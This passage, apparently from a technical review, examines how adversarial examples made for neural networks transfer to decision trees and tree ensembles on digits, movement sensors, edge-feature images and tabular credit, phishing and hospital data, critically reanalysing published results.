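Some of their results support it. They took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7 and shifted each test image towards the average of the other class. This attack needs data but no surrogate model. With a shift of 4 in the L2 norm, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. On malware data, changing an average of fewer than ten of 1,000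 yes/no features cut a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a network's to 72%. They also proved that the shift will fool some inputs if a model's internal features preserve the shift's direction well enough. This proof has little bearing on trees, because an input's path through a tree either changes abruptly or stays the same.

Then they built a data set on which the hypothesis fails. They altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the two had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels therefore identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model cannot. Before the pixels were altered, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, small changes could still fool each model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other.

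A greedy decision tree would probably behave like the linear model here. Splitting on either pixel alone leaves an even mix of 3s and 7s on both sides, so the score G does not improve, even though two levels of splits on these pixels would classify every image correctly. If a network relied on the product of the two pixels, an attack on it would then change pixels that the tree ignores. Weaker versions of this could well occur in real tables, for instance if a debt is dangerous only when it is large relative to the borrower's income.

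### Fragile features in the data

The XOR-like pixels show that transfer depends on which patterns the models learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this the centre of their explanation. They use "feature" for any number f(x) computed from an input, which may combine many pixels or columns. With the two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

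E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it stays useful after the worst permitted change:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the input can make it point to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any predictive feature, however fragile. Two models trained on similar data are therefore likely to learn some of the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses those features will fool both.

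To check that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a network put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class, though the new label looks wrong to a person. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new networks classified 63.3% of test images correctly when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when a fixed rule assigned them. Networks trained normally scored 95.3%. Guessing would give only 10%, so the small changes must have contained real information about the classes.

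They then trained five network architectures on relabelled images made with a single network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Other researchers dispute how widely this explanation applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether a model can learn good general representations from non-robust features alone, as it should if those features are as useful as natural ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other kinds of adversarial examples exist. They cite some that were designed not to transfer and that could teach a new model little.

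Every split in a tree is a feature in this sense, with f(x) = +1 if xⱼ > v and −1 otherwise. Consider a pixel like the one Demontis and colleagues found, with a threshold of 0.002. Suppose it is brightly lit in 80% of 8s and 10% of 9s, and completely black in the rest. If 8s are labelled +1 and 9s −1, the average of y · f(x) is 0.7, so the split is useful. An attacker who can change the pixel by 0.028 can push it past the threshold in every 9 where it is black, so the split classifies every 9 as an 8. The average drops to −0.2, so the feature is non-robust. With a threshold of 0.5, the split is just as useful and the attack has no effect on it.

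This agrees with Andriushchenko and Hein, whose robust training moved the trees' thresholds away from the extremes of brightness. But it explains only why the tree is fragile. For an attack to transfer, the network must also depend on the pixel in the same way. That is plausible when the pixel predicts the label by itself, because both models can learn that a lit pixel suggests an 8. It is less likely when the network has learned a faint pattern spread across hundreds of pixels, because a tree tests only one pixel at a time.

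The theory therefore suggests that attacks should transfer best to trees on data where individual columns are strong predictors. Researchers could test this fairly easily by training forests on the relabelled images and comparing their accuracy on ordinary images with the transfer rate. Ilyas and colleagues did this for networks, but no one appears to have done it with forests.

### What to expect in experiments on trees

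Together, the three theories imply that trees have no typical transfer rate. Transfer should be high on data where many values lie close to a split threshold and single features predict the label, and low where the network relies on combinations of features that greedy splits miss. It should also depend on how many features the attacker can change, as the contrast between digits and malware suggests.

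Attacks should transfer better from a simple, stable surrogate than from a complex one. The choice of surrogate should matter least when the forest is so fragile that almost any change to the input alters its prediction, and more at perturbation budgets where the attack has to push the forest towards a particular wrong answer.

Because of overshoot, a tree's error need not rise steadily with the perturbation budget ε, so a result at one budget may not hold at others.

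## Transfer experiments on images and sensor signals

The claim that adversarial examples made for neural networks also fool decision trees goes back to a 2016 experiment on handwritten digits by Papernot and colleagues. They trained five kinds of model on 50,000 MNIST images: a convolutional neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a single decision tree, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. They also combined the five models into a group that predicts the digit with the most votes. They then made adversarial examples for each of the five models and tested them on all five and the group.

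### How the 2016 experiment attacked each model

To make the results comparable, Papernot and colleagues tuned the attacks so that their changes to the images had similar L1 norms. They used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the network and on logistic regression. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful gradient, so they ran FGSM on a smoothed version. For the support vector machine, which is linear, they moved each image in the direction that most quickly lowers the score of the correct digit.

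The average L1 norm of these changes was 11.5%, which presumably means 0.115 per pixel. That is less than half of ε, as expected if the attack kept every pixel within the valid brightness range, because most of an MNIST image is black and black pixels cannot get darker.

Attacking the tree required a separate method, so Papernot and colleagues devised what they believed was the first attack on decision trees. It starts at the leaf the input reaches and climbs one node at a time. At each node, it searches the branch the input did not take for a leaf with a different class. When it finds one, it changes the input to satisfy the comparisons on the path to that leaf.

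The tree correctly predicts default for the loan applicant with income 0.48, debt 0.35 and late payments 0.20. The leaf's parent, node 2, tests whether debt is at most 0.30, and its other branch leads to a "will repay" leaf. The attack therefore lowers debt by 0.05 and stops. Raising income by slightly more than 0.02 would also have worked, but the attack searches for a nearby leaf rather than the smallest change. Even so, its changes to the digits were tiny, with an average L1 norm of 1.05%, and Papernot and colleagues had no way to scale them up to match those of the other attacks.

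### The transfer matrix

*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) reprinted the full results. Each number is the percentage of altered images that the target misclassified.

| Examples made for | Network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Tree | Nearest neighbour | Voting group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 38.27 | 23.02 | 64.32 | 79.31 | 8.36 | 20.72 |
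| Logistic regression | 6.31 | 91.64 | 91.43 | 87.42 | 11.29 | 44.14 |
| Support vector machine | 2.51 | 36.56 | 100.0 | 80.03 | 5.19 | 15.67 |
| Tree | 0.82 | 12.22 | 8.85 | 89.29 | 3.31 | 5.11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 11.75 | 42.89 | 82.16 | 82.95 | 41.65 | 31.92 |

The tree misclassified 79.31% of the examples made for the network and 87.42% of those made for logistic regression. Papernot and colleagues give the second figure, which is better known, in their introduction.

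The paper's text calls the tree the most vulnerable model, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the network the most resilient, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. The network's range matches the matrix, but 47.20% appears nowhere in it, and the lowest value in the tree's column is 79.31%. The 47.20% may be left over from an earlier version of the experiment. Either way, the tree has the highest average error of the six targets.

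According to the original paper, the perturbation norm in the row of examples made for the tree is about one eleventh of that in the other rows, although the caption in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* describes all the norms as similar. Many of the errors in the tree's row probably have nothing to do with the attack. Logistic regression misclassified 12.22% of the images made for the tree, but a logistic regression model that Papernot and colleagues trained on Amazon's cloud service for another experiment already misclassified 7.83% of unaltered digits. The low numbers in this row therefore mostly show that a very small change designed around one tree's thresholds has little effect on other models. They don't show that attacks transfer more easily from networks to trees than from trees to networks.

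Papernot and colleagues divided the training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each set. Examples made for one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time, and examples made for one neural network fooled the others at least 49% of the time. Transfer between decision trees was weaker. They suggested this was because trees have no derivative, but that did not protect the tree in the matrix. A likelier reason is that the attack on a tree changes only a few pixels, by enough to cross that tree's thresholds. A tree trained on different images may test other pixels, or the same pixels at other thresholds.

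### Transfer or disturbance on the digits

Papernot and colleagues reported no noise baseline for the tree. Nobody seems to have published one for trees on MNIST, although it would be easy to measure.

Without it, the best evidence is in the matrix, and much of it points to disturbance. Out of every 100 images altered to fool the network, the tree got about 79 wrong and the network about 38. So at least 41 must have fooled the tree but not the network, which is more than half of the tree's errors. The tree would have misclassified some of the digits anyway, but even if that accounts for 15 of the 79 errors, many remain.

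These totals aren't enough to calculate the stricter transfer rate, which counts only images that fooled the surrogate network. The tree could have misclassified between 46% and 100% of those images, depending on how much its errors overlapped with the network's.

The tree's error also depended little on which model the examples were made for. The four attacks with large changes had success rates on their own models ranging from 38.27% for the network to 100% for the support vector machine, but the tree's error under them stayed between 79.31% and 87.42%. The support vector machine's error on examples made for other models varied more, from 64.32% to 91.43% under attacks of this size.

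With ten digits, a model that guessed at random would be wrong 90% of the time. The attacked tree was nearly that bad, which is roughly what would happen if the changes sent each image down an arbitrary path. None of the tree's error rates exceeded that of random guessing, unlike the highest error rates of the random forests that Demontis and colleagues attacked. The only hint that the direction of the changes mattered is that examples made for logistic regression caused 7 or 8 more errors per 100 than those made for the network or the support vector machine, even though the changes were similar in size.

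The experiment also provides little evidence about the tree ensembles that people use in practice, because it tested a single decision tree and no random forest or boosted trees. Only one of the voting ensemble's five members is a tree, so the ensemble's 20.72% error on the network's examples cannot be used to estimate a forest's error. The perturbation size, ε = 0.25, is large for trees on MNIST because many of their thresholds lie just above the pixel value for black.

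### Movement sensors

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, tested both a single tree and a forest on data without MNIST's black pixels. Their models recognise what a person is doing, such as walking or sitting, from an accelerometer, which measures movement along three axes. They used three public data sets:

- UCI: 30 people in a laboratory, each with a smartphone at the waist, performing six activities.
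- MHEALTH: ten people outside the laboratory with sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle. Sah and Ghasemzadeh kept eleven of the twelve activities.
- Daily Log: seven people going about their normal routines with a phone and a watch, with six activities.

They cut the recordings into windows of 2.56 seconds, computed 45 statistics from each window, and rescaled these features to between −1 and 1. They used the same features to train a small neural network, a decision tree, a forest of 100 trees, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

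The attacker used the network as the surrogate, with ε = 0.5, a quarter of each feature's range. Of the five attacks, FGSM takes a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes 50 small ones, like PGD without the random start. The third adds momentum to BIM, and the fourth changes only the most influential features. The fifth, the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for the smallest change that fools the network. Each attack also had a targeted version, which tried to make the model output "sitting".

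The table gives the percentage of altered windows that fooled each model. For the targeted attack, this is the percentage that the model labelled "sitting".

| Data and attack | Network | Single tree | Forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI, FGSM | 94.8 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| UCI, Carlini–Wagner | 100.0 | 43.7 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| UCI, BIM aimed at "sitting" | 99.3 | 25.0 | 41.6 | 40.0 |
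| MHEALTH, FGSM | 87.1 | 89.5 | 84.9 | 74.5 |
| MHEALTH, Carlini–Wagner | 100.0 | 38.9 | 12.0 | 14.2 |
| MHEALTH, BIM aimed at "sitting" | 98.5 | 18.9 | 5.2 | 72.3 |
| Daily Log, FGSM | 78.1 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| Daily Log, Carlini–Wagner | 100.0 | 50.8 | 12.0 | 6.1 |
| Daily Log, BIM aimed at "sitting" | 92.3 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh concluded that decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were more robust than other models to both targeted and untargeted attacks, and recommended them for wearable devices. For trees, their results support the claim of robustness only against targeted attacks, which fooled the single tree between 0.2% and 25% of the time. Untargeted attacks using FGSM and the two versions of BIM fooled it between 80% and 90% of the time on every data set. On MHEALTH and Daily Log, untargeted FGSM fooled the tree more often than it fooled the network,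 as it had on the digits.

Error rates this high mean that the tree's predictions contained almost no information about the activity. Random guessing gives an error of 83% with six equally common activities and 91% with eleven. On Daily Log, BIM fooled the tree 80% of the time, but it fooled the forest, logistic regression, the support vector machine and the nearest-neighbour classifier only 52% to 55% of the time.

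A tree that guessed at random would answer "sitting" about 17% of the time with six activities and 9% with eleven. BIM's targeted attacks beat those rates on UCI (25%) and MHEALTH (19%), but succeeded only 6% of the time on Daily Log. The tree usually gave a wrong answer but rarely the one the attacker wanted, which is how a disturbed model would behave, so the low targeted scores don't necessarily mean that it resisted the attack.

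The forest on UCI is the exception. BIM made it answer "sitting" 41.6% of the time, and the version with momentum reached 54.9%. Evenly scattered answers would be unlikely to produce rates this high, so the push toward "sitting" computed on the network probably carried over in part. Another possible explanation is that the forest tends to answer "sitting" whenever its inputs are far from the training data. Testing it with random changes of the same size would show whether it does. On the other two data sets, the forest's targeted scores never went above 6%.

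### Small changes and the value of averaging

The Carlini–Wagner results are more informative about fragility, because that attack stops at a change barely large enough to fool the network. These changes fooled logistic regression, the support vector machine and the nearest-neighbour classifier 3% to 15% of the time, and the single tree 39% to 51% of the time. The attack raised the tree's error from 27% to roughly 44% on UCI, from 8% to roughly 39% on MHEALTH and from 15% to roughly 51% on Daily Log.

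These differences are approximate because the attack scores seem to exclude some windows that the models already got wrong. For example, the attack score for the nearest-neighbour classifier on UCI was 7%, although the classifier's error on unaltered test windows was 21%.

The forest did much better. On Daily Log, its error rose only from about 10% to 12%, while the single tree's rose from 15% to 51%. The tree had reached 100% accuracy on its training data, which usually requires many small boxes, some around just a few examples. A slight change can move an input out of such a box. Each tree in a forest has the same weakness, but the trees place their thresholds differently, so a slight change is unlikely to flip most of them at once. A forest may therefore be less vulnerable to small changes than a result for one fully grown tree suggests. Under FGSM at ε = 0.5, averaging helped much less.

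Sah and Ghasemzadeh also attacked the tree directly on UCI data, using the leaf-search attack from 2016 and a region-based attack, which looks for the closest box of inputs that the tree classifies differently. These attacks fooled the tree about 40% of the time and transferred poorly to the other models. Examples made for the network with BIM fooled the same tree 86% of the time. This comparison is suspicious, because an exact search of every box within 0.5 of the input in each feature would find any change that BIM found, and so would fool the tree at least as often. Either the search missed some boxes, or it used a different measure of the size of the change, with a tighter limit.

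Examples made for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled the tree 85.3% of the time, nearly the same as the 85.9% for FGSM examples made for the network. As with the digits, the choice of surrogate hardly mattered when large perturbations were allowed. Sah and Ghasemzadeh report no noise baseline either.

The attacks altered the 45 statistics, not the recorded movement, and did so without keeping them consistent with one another. Some of the altered windows may have combinations of statistics that no real movement could produce, so a person trying to fool a fitness tracker might not be able to create them.

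### Photographs reduced to edges

Decision trees rarely classify images well from raw pixels. Older image systems often compute hand-designed features first, and this step might filter out an attack before it reaches the tree. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested this idea with histograms of oriented gradients. These gradients are differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not gradients of a loss. The method divides an image into square cells and records the strength of the edges in several directions within each cell. In the basic setting, a photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 64 cells with six directions each, which gives the tree 384 features.

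Hsain and colleagues used VGG16 as the surrogate, a large convolutional network pretrained on a bigger image collection, and trained it further on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with FGSM and ten-step PGD, computed the edge features of the altered photographs, and passed these to classifiers trained only on clean photographs. The decision tree had a maximum depth of ten. At ε = 4/255, a far smaller perturbation limit than in the experiments on digits and movement, its accuracy fell from 35.2% to 20.8% under FGSM and to 23.4% under PGD. At 8/255 it fell to 14.9% under FGSM and 20.0% under PGD, compared with 10% for random guessing.

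Hsain and colleagues conclude that edge features provide no inherent protection, but much of the tree's drop in accuracy may come from how they measured it. They attacked the training images, and the clean accuracies they list for their two convolutional networks (98% and 90%) match the accuracies on training images, not those on test images (89% and 84%). They apparently scored the other classifiers on their training images too. They do report one measure on unseen images, from cross-validation, in which each model trains on four fifths of the data and predicts the rest. The table compares the cross-validation result with the other results in the basic setting at ε = 4/255.

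| Classifier | Unseen clean images | Training images, clean | Training images, PGD | Training images, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.9% | 54.3% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 43.2% | 31.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 32.5% | 27.4% |

The tree classified 23.4% of unseen clean photographs correctly, the same as for training photographs altered by PGD. The attack may have done little more than remove the benefit of having memorised the training images. A tree can memorise an image by isolating it in a small box with the right answer, and almost any change to the image's edges could move it out of that box. If this explanation is right, FGSM lowered the tree's accuracy by only 2.6 points at 4/255. The drop at 8/255 would be 8.5 points, which is harder to dismiss.

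The linear support vector machine gives better evidence that attacks on VGG16 can still work after images are converted to edges. Its accuracy was nearly the same on seen and unseen images, so it had memorised very little, but FGSM still reduced its accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4%. Random changes might explain part of this loss too. Noise creates faint edges in smooth areas such as sky, and the conversion then rescales the edges in each area by their overall strength, so faint ones can become prominent.

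Rescaling over larger areas should reduce this problem. When Hsain and colleagues used blocks of three by three cells instead of single cells, accuracy under FGSM rose from 30.4% to 59.7% for the nearest-neighbour classifier and from 31.0% to 59.8% for the kernel support vector machine. The tree's accuracy under FGSM went from 20.8% to 20.2%, although its clean accuracy improved from 35.2% to 41.2%. In every setting at 4/255, the tree's accuracy under FGSM was between 18.5% and 23.1%, so the changes to the edge features that helped other classifiers barely affected it. Hsain and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

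### Why FGSM did better than PGD

PGD is usually the stronger attack, and it cut the accuracy of the surrogate, VGG16, to about 1%, compared with 18% for FGSM. But FGSM did more damage to the four classifiers that used edge features in all 32 comparisons (eight settings for each classifier). Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD's repeated steps exploit complex patterns specific to VGG16, which disappear when the method reduces the photograph to edges, while FGSM's single step disrupts simple edges more directly.

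The conversion to edges can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM also transferred better than PGD to AlexNet, an older convolutional network that works on the photographs themselves. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 90% to 77% under FGSM and to 83% under PGD. Both results would make sense if PGD exploits the surrogate's peculiarities more than FGSM does. This would also fit the theory that attacks transfer badly when they settle on a maximum of the loss that other models don't share. The movement data are less clear. FGSM fooled the single tree slightly more often than BIM on MHEALTH and Daily Log, with almost no difference on UCI, and the results for the forest showed no consistent pattern.

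The size of the perturbation could also matter. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε. PGD can move a pixel up in one step and down in the next, so many pixels may end up closer to their original values. If a tree fails mainly because its inputs have been disturbed, regardless of direction, the attack with the larger average change should fool it more often.

The paper's measurements do not settle this. Hsain and colleagues compared the original and altered photographs at 8/255 using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of pixel values are proportional. They found 0.831 for FGSM and 0.832 for PGD, which would suggest that the two attacks changed the photographs by similar amounts. But both numbers are far too low, because changing every pixel of a photograph of ordinary brightness by 8/255 should leave a similarity above 0.99. Either the calculation used something other than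 the raw pixels, or the attacks made larger changes than the paper reports. Scaling FGSM's changes down to the average size of PGD's and rerunning both attacks would separate the effect of size from the effect of direction.

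## Transfer experiments on credit, phishing and hospital records

Features in a table can have different scales and types, and some combinations of values are impossible, whereas the pixels in an image all have the same scale and any combination of their values makes a valid image. A loan application, for example, may include an income, a number of bank accounts and a type of housing. An attack that changes every feature slightly, as FGSM does, could produce an invalid application, such as one that lists 2.03 children.

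*Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) lists other complications. Many values are missing, attackers cannot change some features in real life, and the features have very different ranges. In one of the paper's loan tables, the smallest and largest numbers are about a billion apart. A distance computed on the raw values would depend almost entirely on the features with the largest numbers.

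### Valid records and small changes

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four kinds of rule to define a valid record:

- Immutability: the attacker cannot change certain features, such as a patient's blood type.
- Boundaries: each feature has a lowest and a highest permitted value.
- Types: some features must be whole numbers or belong to a fixed set of categories.
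- Relationships: some features limit others. For example, an applicant cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total.

A gradient attack can take a relationship into account if it becomes a number. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an earlier version of the work, give each rule a penalty that is 0 when the record obeys it and grows as the record moves further from obeying it. For the rule about accounts, the penalty is

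max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

so a record with 12 open accounts and 10 in total has a penalty of 2. In the 2023 experiments, which tested transfer between neural networks, attackers who ignored the rules had no success at all, because any invalid record counted as a failure.

Researchers disagree on how to measure the size of a change to tabular data. Mathov and colleagues count the features that change, because an attacker has to alter each one in real life. Simonetto and colleagues use the L2 norm, with a budget of ε = 0.5. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, this budget allows a change of half the range in one feature, or a tenth of the range in each of 25 features.

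A budget of 0.5 lets a numeric feature change by half its range, which can be a lot. If the highest income in the data is $1 million, an applicant's income could go from $50,000 to $550,000. But the same budget rules out any change of category if the distance applies to the usual encoding, in which each category has its own entry of 0 or 1. Swapping one category for another changes two entries by 1 each, a distance of about 1.41.

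### An attack in two stages

The most complete transfer experiment on tables comes from Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They used the attack from the 2024 paper, which works as follows:

1. Take a record that the surrogate classifies correctly.
2. Run a version of PGD for ten steps, starting once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. Each step raises the surrogate's loss minus the penalties for broken rules. The first steps are large, and the attack halves the step size when the loss stops improving.
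3. After each step, repair the rules that define one feature in terms of others. If a table contains the ratio of debt to income, for example, the attack recalculates the ratio from the new debt and income.
4. If this fails, run a genetic search. It keeps a population of altered records, and in each of 100 generations it produces 100 new ones by combining and changing them. It favours records that lower the surrogate's confidence in the right answer, break fewer rules and stay closer to the original.
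5. Accept the altered record only if it fools the surrogate, obeys every rule and stays within the budget. Otherwise, return the original record unchanged.

The genetic search needs only the model's probabilities, so it also works on trees. The gradient stage does not.

Djilani and colleagues used three data sets:

- Credit: about 1.2 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club, a fifth of which the borrowers failed to repay. There are 28 features and ten relationship rules, and the attacker cannot change the 19 features that the platform controls.
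- Phishing: 11,430 web addresses, half of them fraudulent, with 63 features such as length and punctuation. There are 14 relationship rules.
- Hospital: 91,713 intensive-care patients, about 9% of whom died. There are 186 features and about 30 relationship rules.

The attacks targeted only the class that matters most in each data set: loans that borrowers fail to repay, phishing addresses and patients who died. The reported robust accuracy is therefore recall, the share of that class that the model still identifies after the attack. On credit data, a recall of 64.6% means that the model still flags 64.6% of the bad loans. Recall does not count good loans that the model wrongly flags.

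The targets included a random forest and boosted trees (XGBoost). The five surrogates were neural networks with quite different designs. RLN learns how strongly to penalise each weight, which leaves few connections. STG learns which features to ignore, and TabNet chooses features in several steps. TabTransformer uses the attention mechanism of language models to combine categories, and VIME first learns from incomplete records. Djilani and colleagues also used two pretrained models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL.

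### From networks to trees

The table gives the two tree ensembles' percentage recall on records altered to fool each surrogate. Lower recall means a stronger attack.

| Records | Credit: forest | Credit: XGBoost | Phishing: forest | Phishing: XGBoost | Hospital: forest | Hospital: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 64.6 | 67.9 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 49.3 | 80.4 |
| Direct attack on the target | 27.5 | 10.3 | 48.3 | 16.3 | 11.0 | 35.7 |
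| Made for RLN | 7.8 | 11.8 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 46.9 | 70.7 |
| Made for STG | 55.4 | 58.5 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 47.2 | 73.2 |
| Made for TabNet | 28.1 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 67.4 |
| Made for TabTransformer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 79.9 | 46.6 | 39.6 | 60.8 |
| Made for VIME | 6.5 | 10.2 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 42.6 | 66.5 |
| Made for TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| Made for TabICL | 34.8 | 36.8 | 86.5 | 61.3 | 27.7 | 56.7 |

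On credit data, the attack made for VIME cut the forest's recall from 64.6% to 6.5% and XGBoost's from 67.9% to 10.2%. The attack made for STG lowered recall only to 55.4% and 58.5%, respectively. No surrogate was best on all three datasets. VIME was one of the weaker surrogates on phishing data, and TabNet, the weakest there, was the best against the forest on hospital data.

The forest was much harder to fool on phishing data. No transferred attack brought its recall below 76%, while XGBoost's recall fell to 46.6% on records made for TabTransformer.

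Djilani and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the results rarely varied by more than about a percentage point. All five runs attacked the same trained models, so they do not show how much the results would differ for another forest trained on the same data.

### How many records the attack altered

STG appears to be a poor surrogate on credit data mainly because the attack seldom succeeded against STG itself. When the attack fails on a record, it returns the original, which the target then classifies. STG's recall fell only from 66.0% to 52.6%, so the attack altered about 13 of every 100 bad loans, and the forest's recall could not have fallen by more than about 13 percentage points.

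Dividing the fall in the forest's recall by the share of records altered gives a fairer comparison.

| Surrogate | Credit records altered, per 100 | Fall in forest's recall, in points | Fall per 100 altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | 64.3 | 58.1 | 90 |
| RLN | 68.1 | 56.8 | 83 |
| STG | 13.4 | 9.2 | 69 |
| TabTransformer | 64.6 | 43.3 | 67 |
| TabNet | 67.2 | 36.5 | 54 |

Measured this way, STG did about as well as TabTransformer and better than TabNet. The comparison still favors STG somewhat, because the few records on which an attack succeeds against a robust network are probably borderline cases, on which a forest is also easier to fool. But the results do not show that STG's gradients point in the wrong direction for trees.

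On phishing data, by contrast, the scores were low because the attack transferred poorly. The attack on RLN altered about 84 of every 100 phishing addresses, but the forest's recall fell by only 19.6 points. Most of these changes fooled RLN but not the forest.

On hospital data, both effects matter. The attack altered the records of 74 of every 100 dying patients for TabNet, but only 17 for RLN and 14 for STG. Even without an attack, the forest identifies only about half of the patients who die, presumably the clearest cases. The attacks on RLN and STG probably succeeded mostly on borderline patients, many of whom the forest already missed. The attack on TabNet also succeeded on many clear cases.

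That doesn't explain why the same records lowered XGBoost's recall by only 13 points. The forest's correct predictions may be easier to overturn, since the direct attack also left its recall much lower than XGBoost's. Whatever the reason, results for a forest are a poor guide to results for boosted trees, even on the same records.

### Direction or disturbance

Djilani and colleagues include a control, but it consists of the unaltered records, so it cannot serve as a noise baseline.

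Measuring only recall makes it even harder to tell a well-aimed change from a random one. If random changes make the forest predict that every borrower will repay, its recall on bad loans falls to zero. A recall of 6.5% is therefore less conclusive than an error rate of 93.5% over both classes would be. Attacking good loans as well would show whether the forest makes the opposite mistake equally often.

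There are still good reasons to think the direction of the changes mattered on these tables. The attacks on VIME, TabTransformer and TabNet altered similar numbers of credit records with the same budget, but the forest's recall was 6.5%, 21.3% and 28.1% respectively. The attacks on RLN, TabTransformer and TabNet altered almost equal numbers of phishing addresses, but XGBoost's recall was 57.0%, 46.6% and 77.9%. If any disturbance were enough to fool the trees, these results should be closer together. However, the changes may have differed in size within the budget, so these comparisons can't fully replace a noise baseline.

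The direct attack on the forest used a genetic search that produced up to 10,000 candidates, many of them partly random, for each bad loan the forest had identified. The search still failed on 27.5% of all the bad loans, which also suggests that the forest was not so fragile that almost any valid change could fool it.

### When a transferred attack beats a direct one

The attack on VIME left the forest's recall at 6.5%, while the attack on the forest itself left it at 27.5%. Every record altered for VIME obeys the rules and stays within the budget, so a perfect direct attack could have used the same records and done at least as much harm. The actual direct attack therefore missed a successful change for at least 21 of every 100 bad loans.

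The direct attack on a tree ensemble cannot use the gradient stage, which is the more effective stage against VIME. On credit data, the gradient stage alone cut VIME's recall from 67.1% to 3.6%. When Simonetto and colleagues ran only the genetic search on VIME in 2024, its recall was 24.1%, close to the forest's 27.5%. The forest may therefore be no harder to fool than VIME, and the surrogate may help mainly by giving the attacker a gradient to follow. That advantage depends on the network, since in the same tests on credit data the genetic search alone did better than the gradient stage against TabTransformer and TabNet.

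Trees also make the search less efficient because it compares candidates partly by the target's probabilities, which do not change until a feature crosses a threshold. Djilani and colleagues found that the number of generations mattered mainly on phishing data and for the forest and XGBoost. A longer search would probably have found more of the changes that the default one missed. An exact solver, which can find the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble, would show how many remained.

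The transferred attack was stronger than the direct attack only against the forest trained on credit data. Against XGBoost trained on the same data, the transferred attack from VIME and the direct attack were about equally strong, at 10.2% and 10.3%. On phishing data, the direct attack was far stronger against both ensembles. On hospital data, it was far stronger against XGBoost and slightly stronger against the forest.

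Other direct attacks may do better. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the target model's predictions. On a data set of credit-card applications, it succeeded 95.84% of the time against XGBoost and 96.05% of the time against CatBoost, another boosted-tree system. These percentages are not comparable with those from the Lending Club experiment because the data and the limits on the changes differ. The study did not test whether applications altered to fool one model would also fool others.

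### Pretrained models as surrogates

An attacker normally has to train a surrogate, but pretrained table models make this step much easier. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and their developers trained them on large numbers of synthetic tables. To use one on a new task, the attacker supplies some labelled records as context together with the record to classify, and the model makes its prediction without further training. Both stages of the attack work on it because it is still a neural network.

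On credit data, the pretrained models were weaker surrogates than most of the ordinary networks. Examples made for TabPFNv2 left the forest's recall at 30.8% and XGBoost's at 32.7%, compared with less than 12% for examples made for RLN or VIME. Part of the gap arose because the attack on TabPFNv2 changed only about half of the bad loans.

The two pretrained models were better surrogates on the hospital and phishing data than on the credit data. On the hospital data, they lowered XGBoost's recall more than any other surrogate, to 57.3% and 56.7%, and only TabNet did better against the forest. On the phishing data, TabPFNv2 lowered XGBoost's recall to 53.1%, and only TabTransformer lowered it further. An attacker would therefore lose little by using a pretrained model on these two data sets.

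One possible reason is that some of TabICL's synthetic training tables come from models built with XGBoost. TabICL may have learned to make predictions that change abruptly at thresholds, as a tree's do. Djilani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

These results apply to an attacker with good data, because the ordinary networks and the tree ensembles come from the same benchmark and were apparently trained on the same records. To test an attacker with less information, Djilani and colleagues used each pretrained model as both surrogate and target, and gave the surrogate only a tenth of the target's context. On credit data, TabPFNv2's recall was 46.0% with the reduced context, compared with 9.2% when both copies had the same context. The reduction mattered much less on hospital data, where recall was 36.9%, compared with 30.8%.

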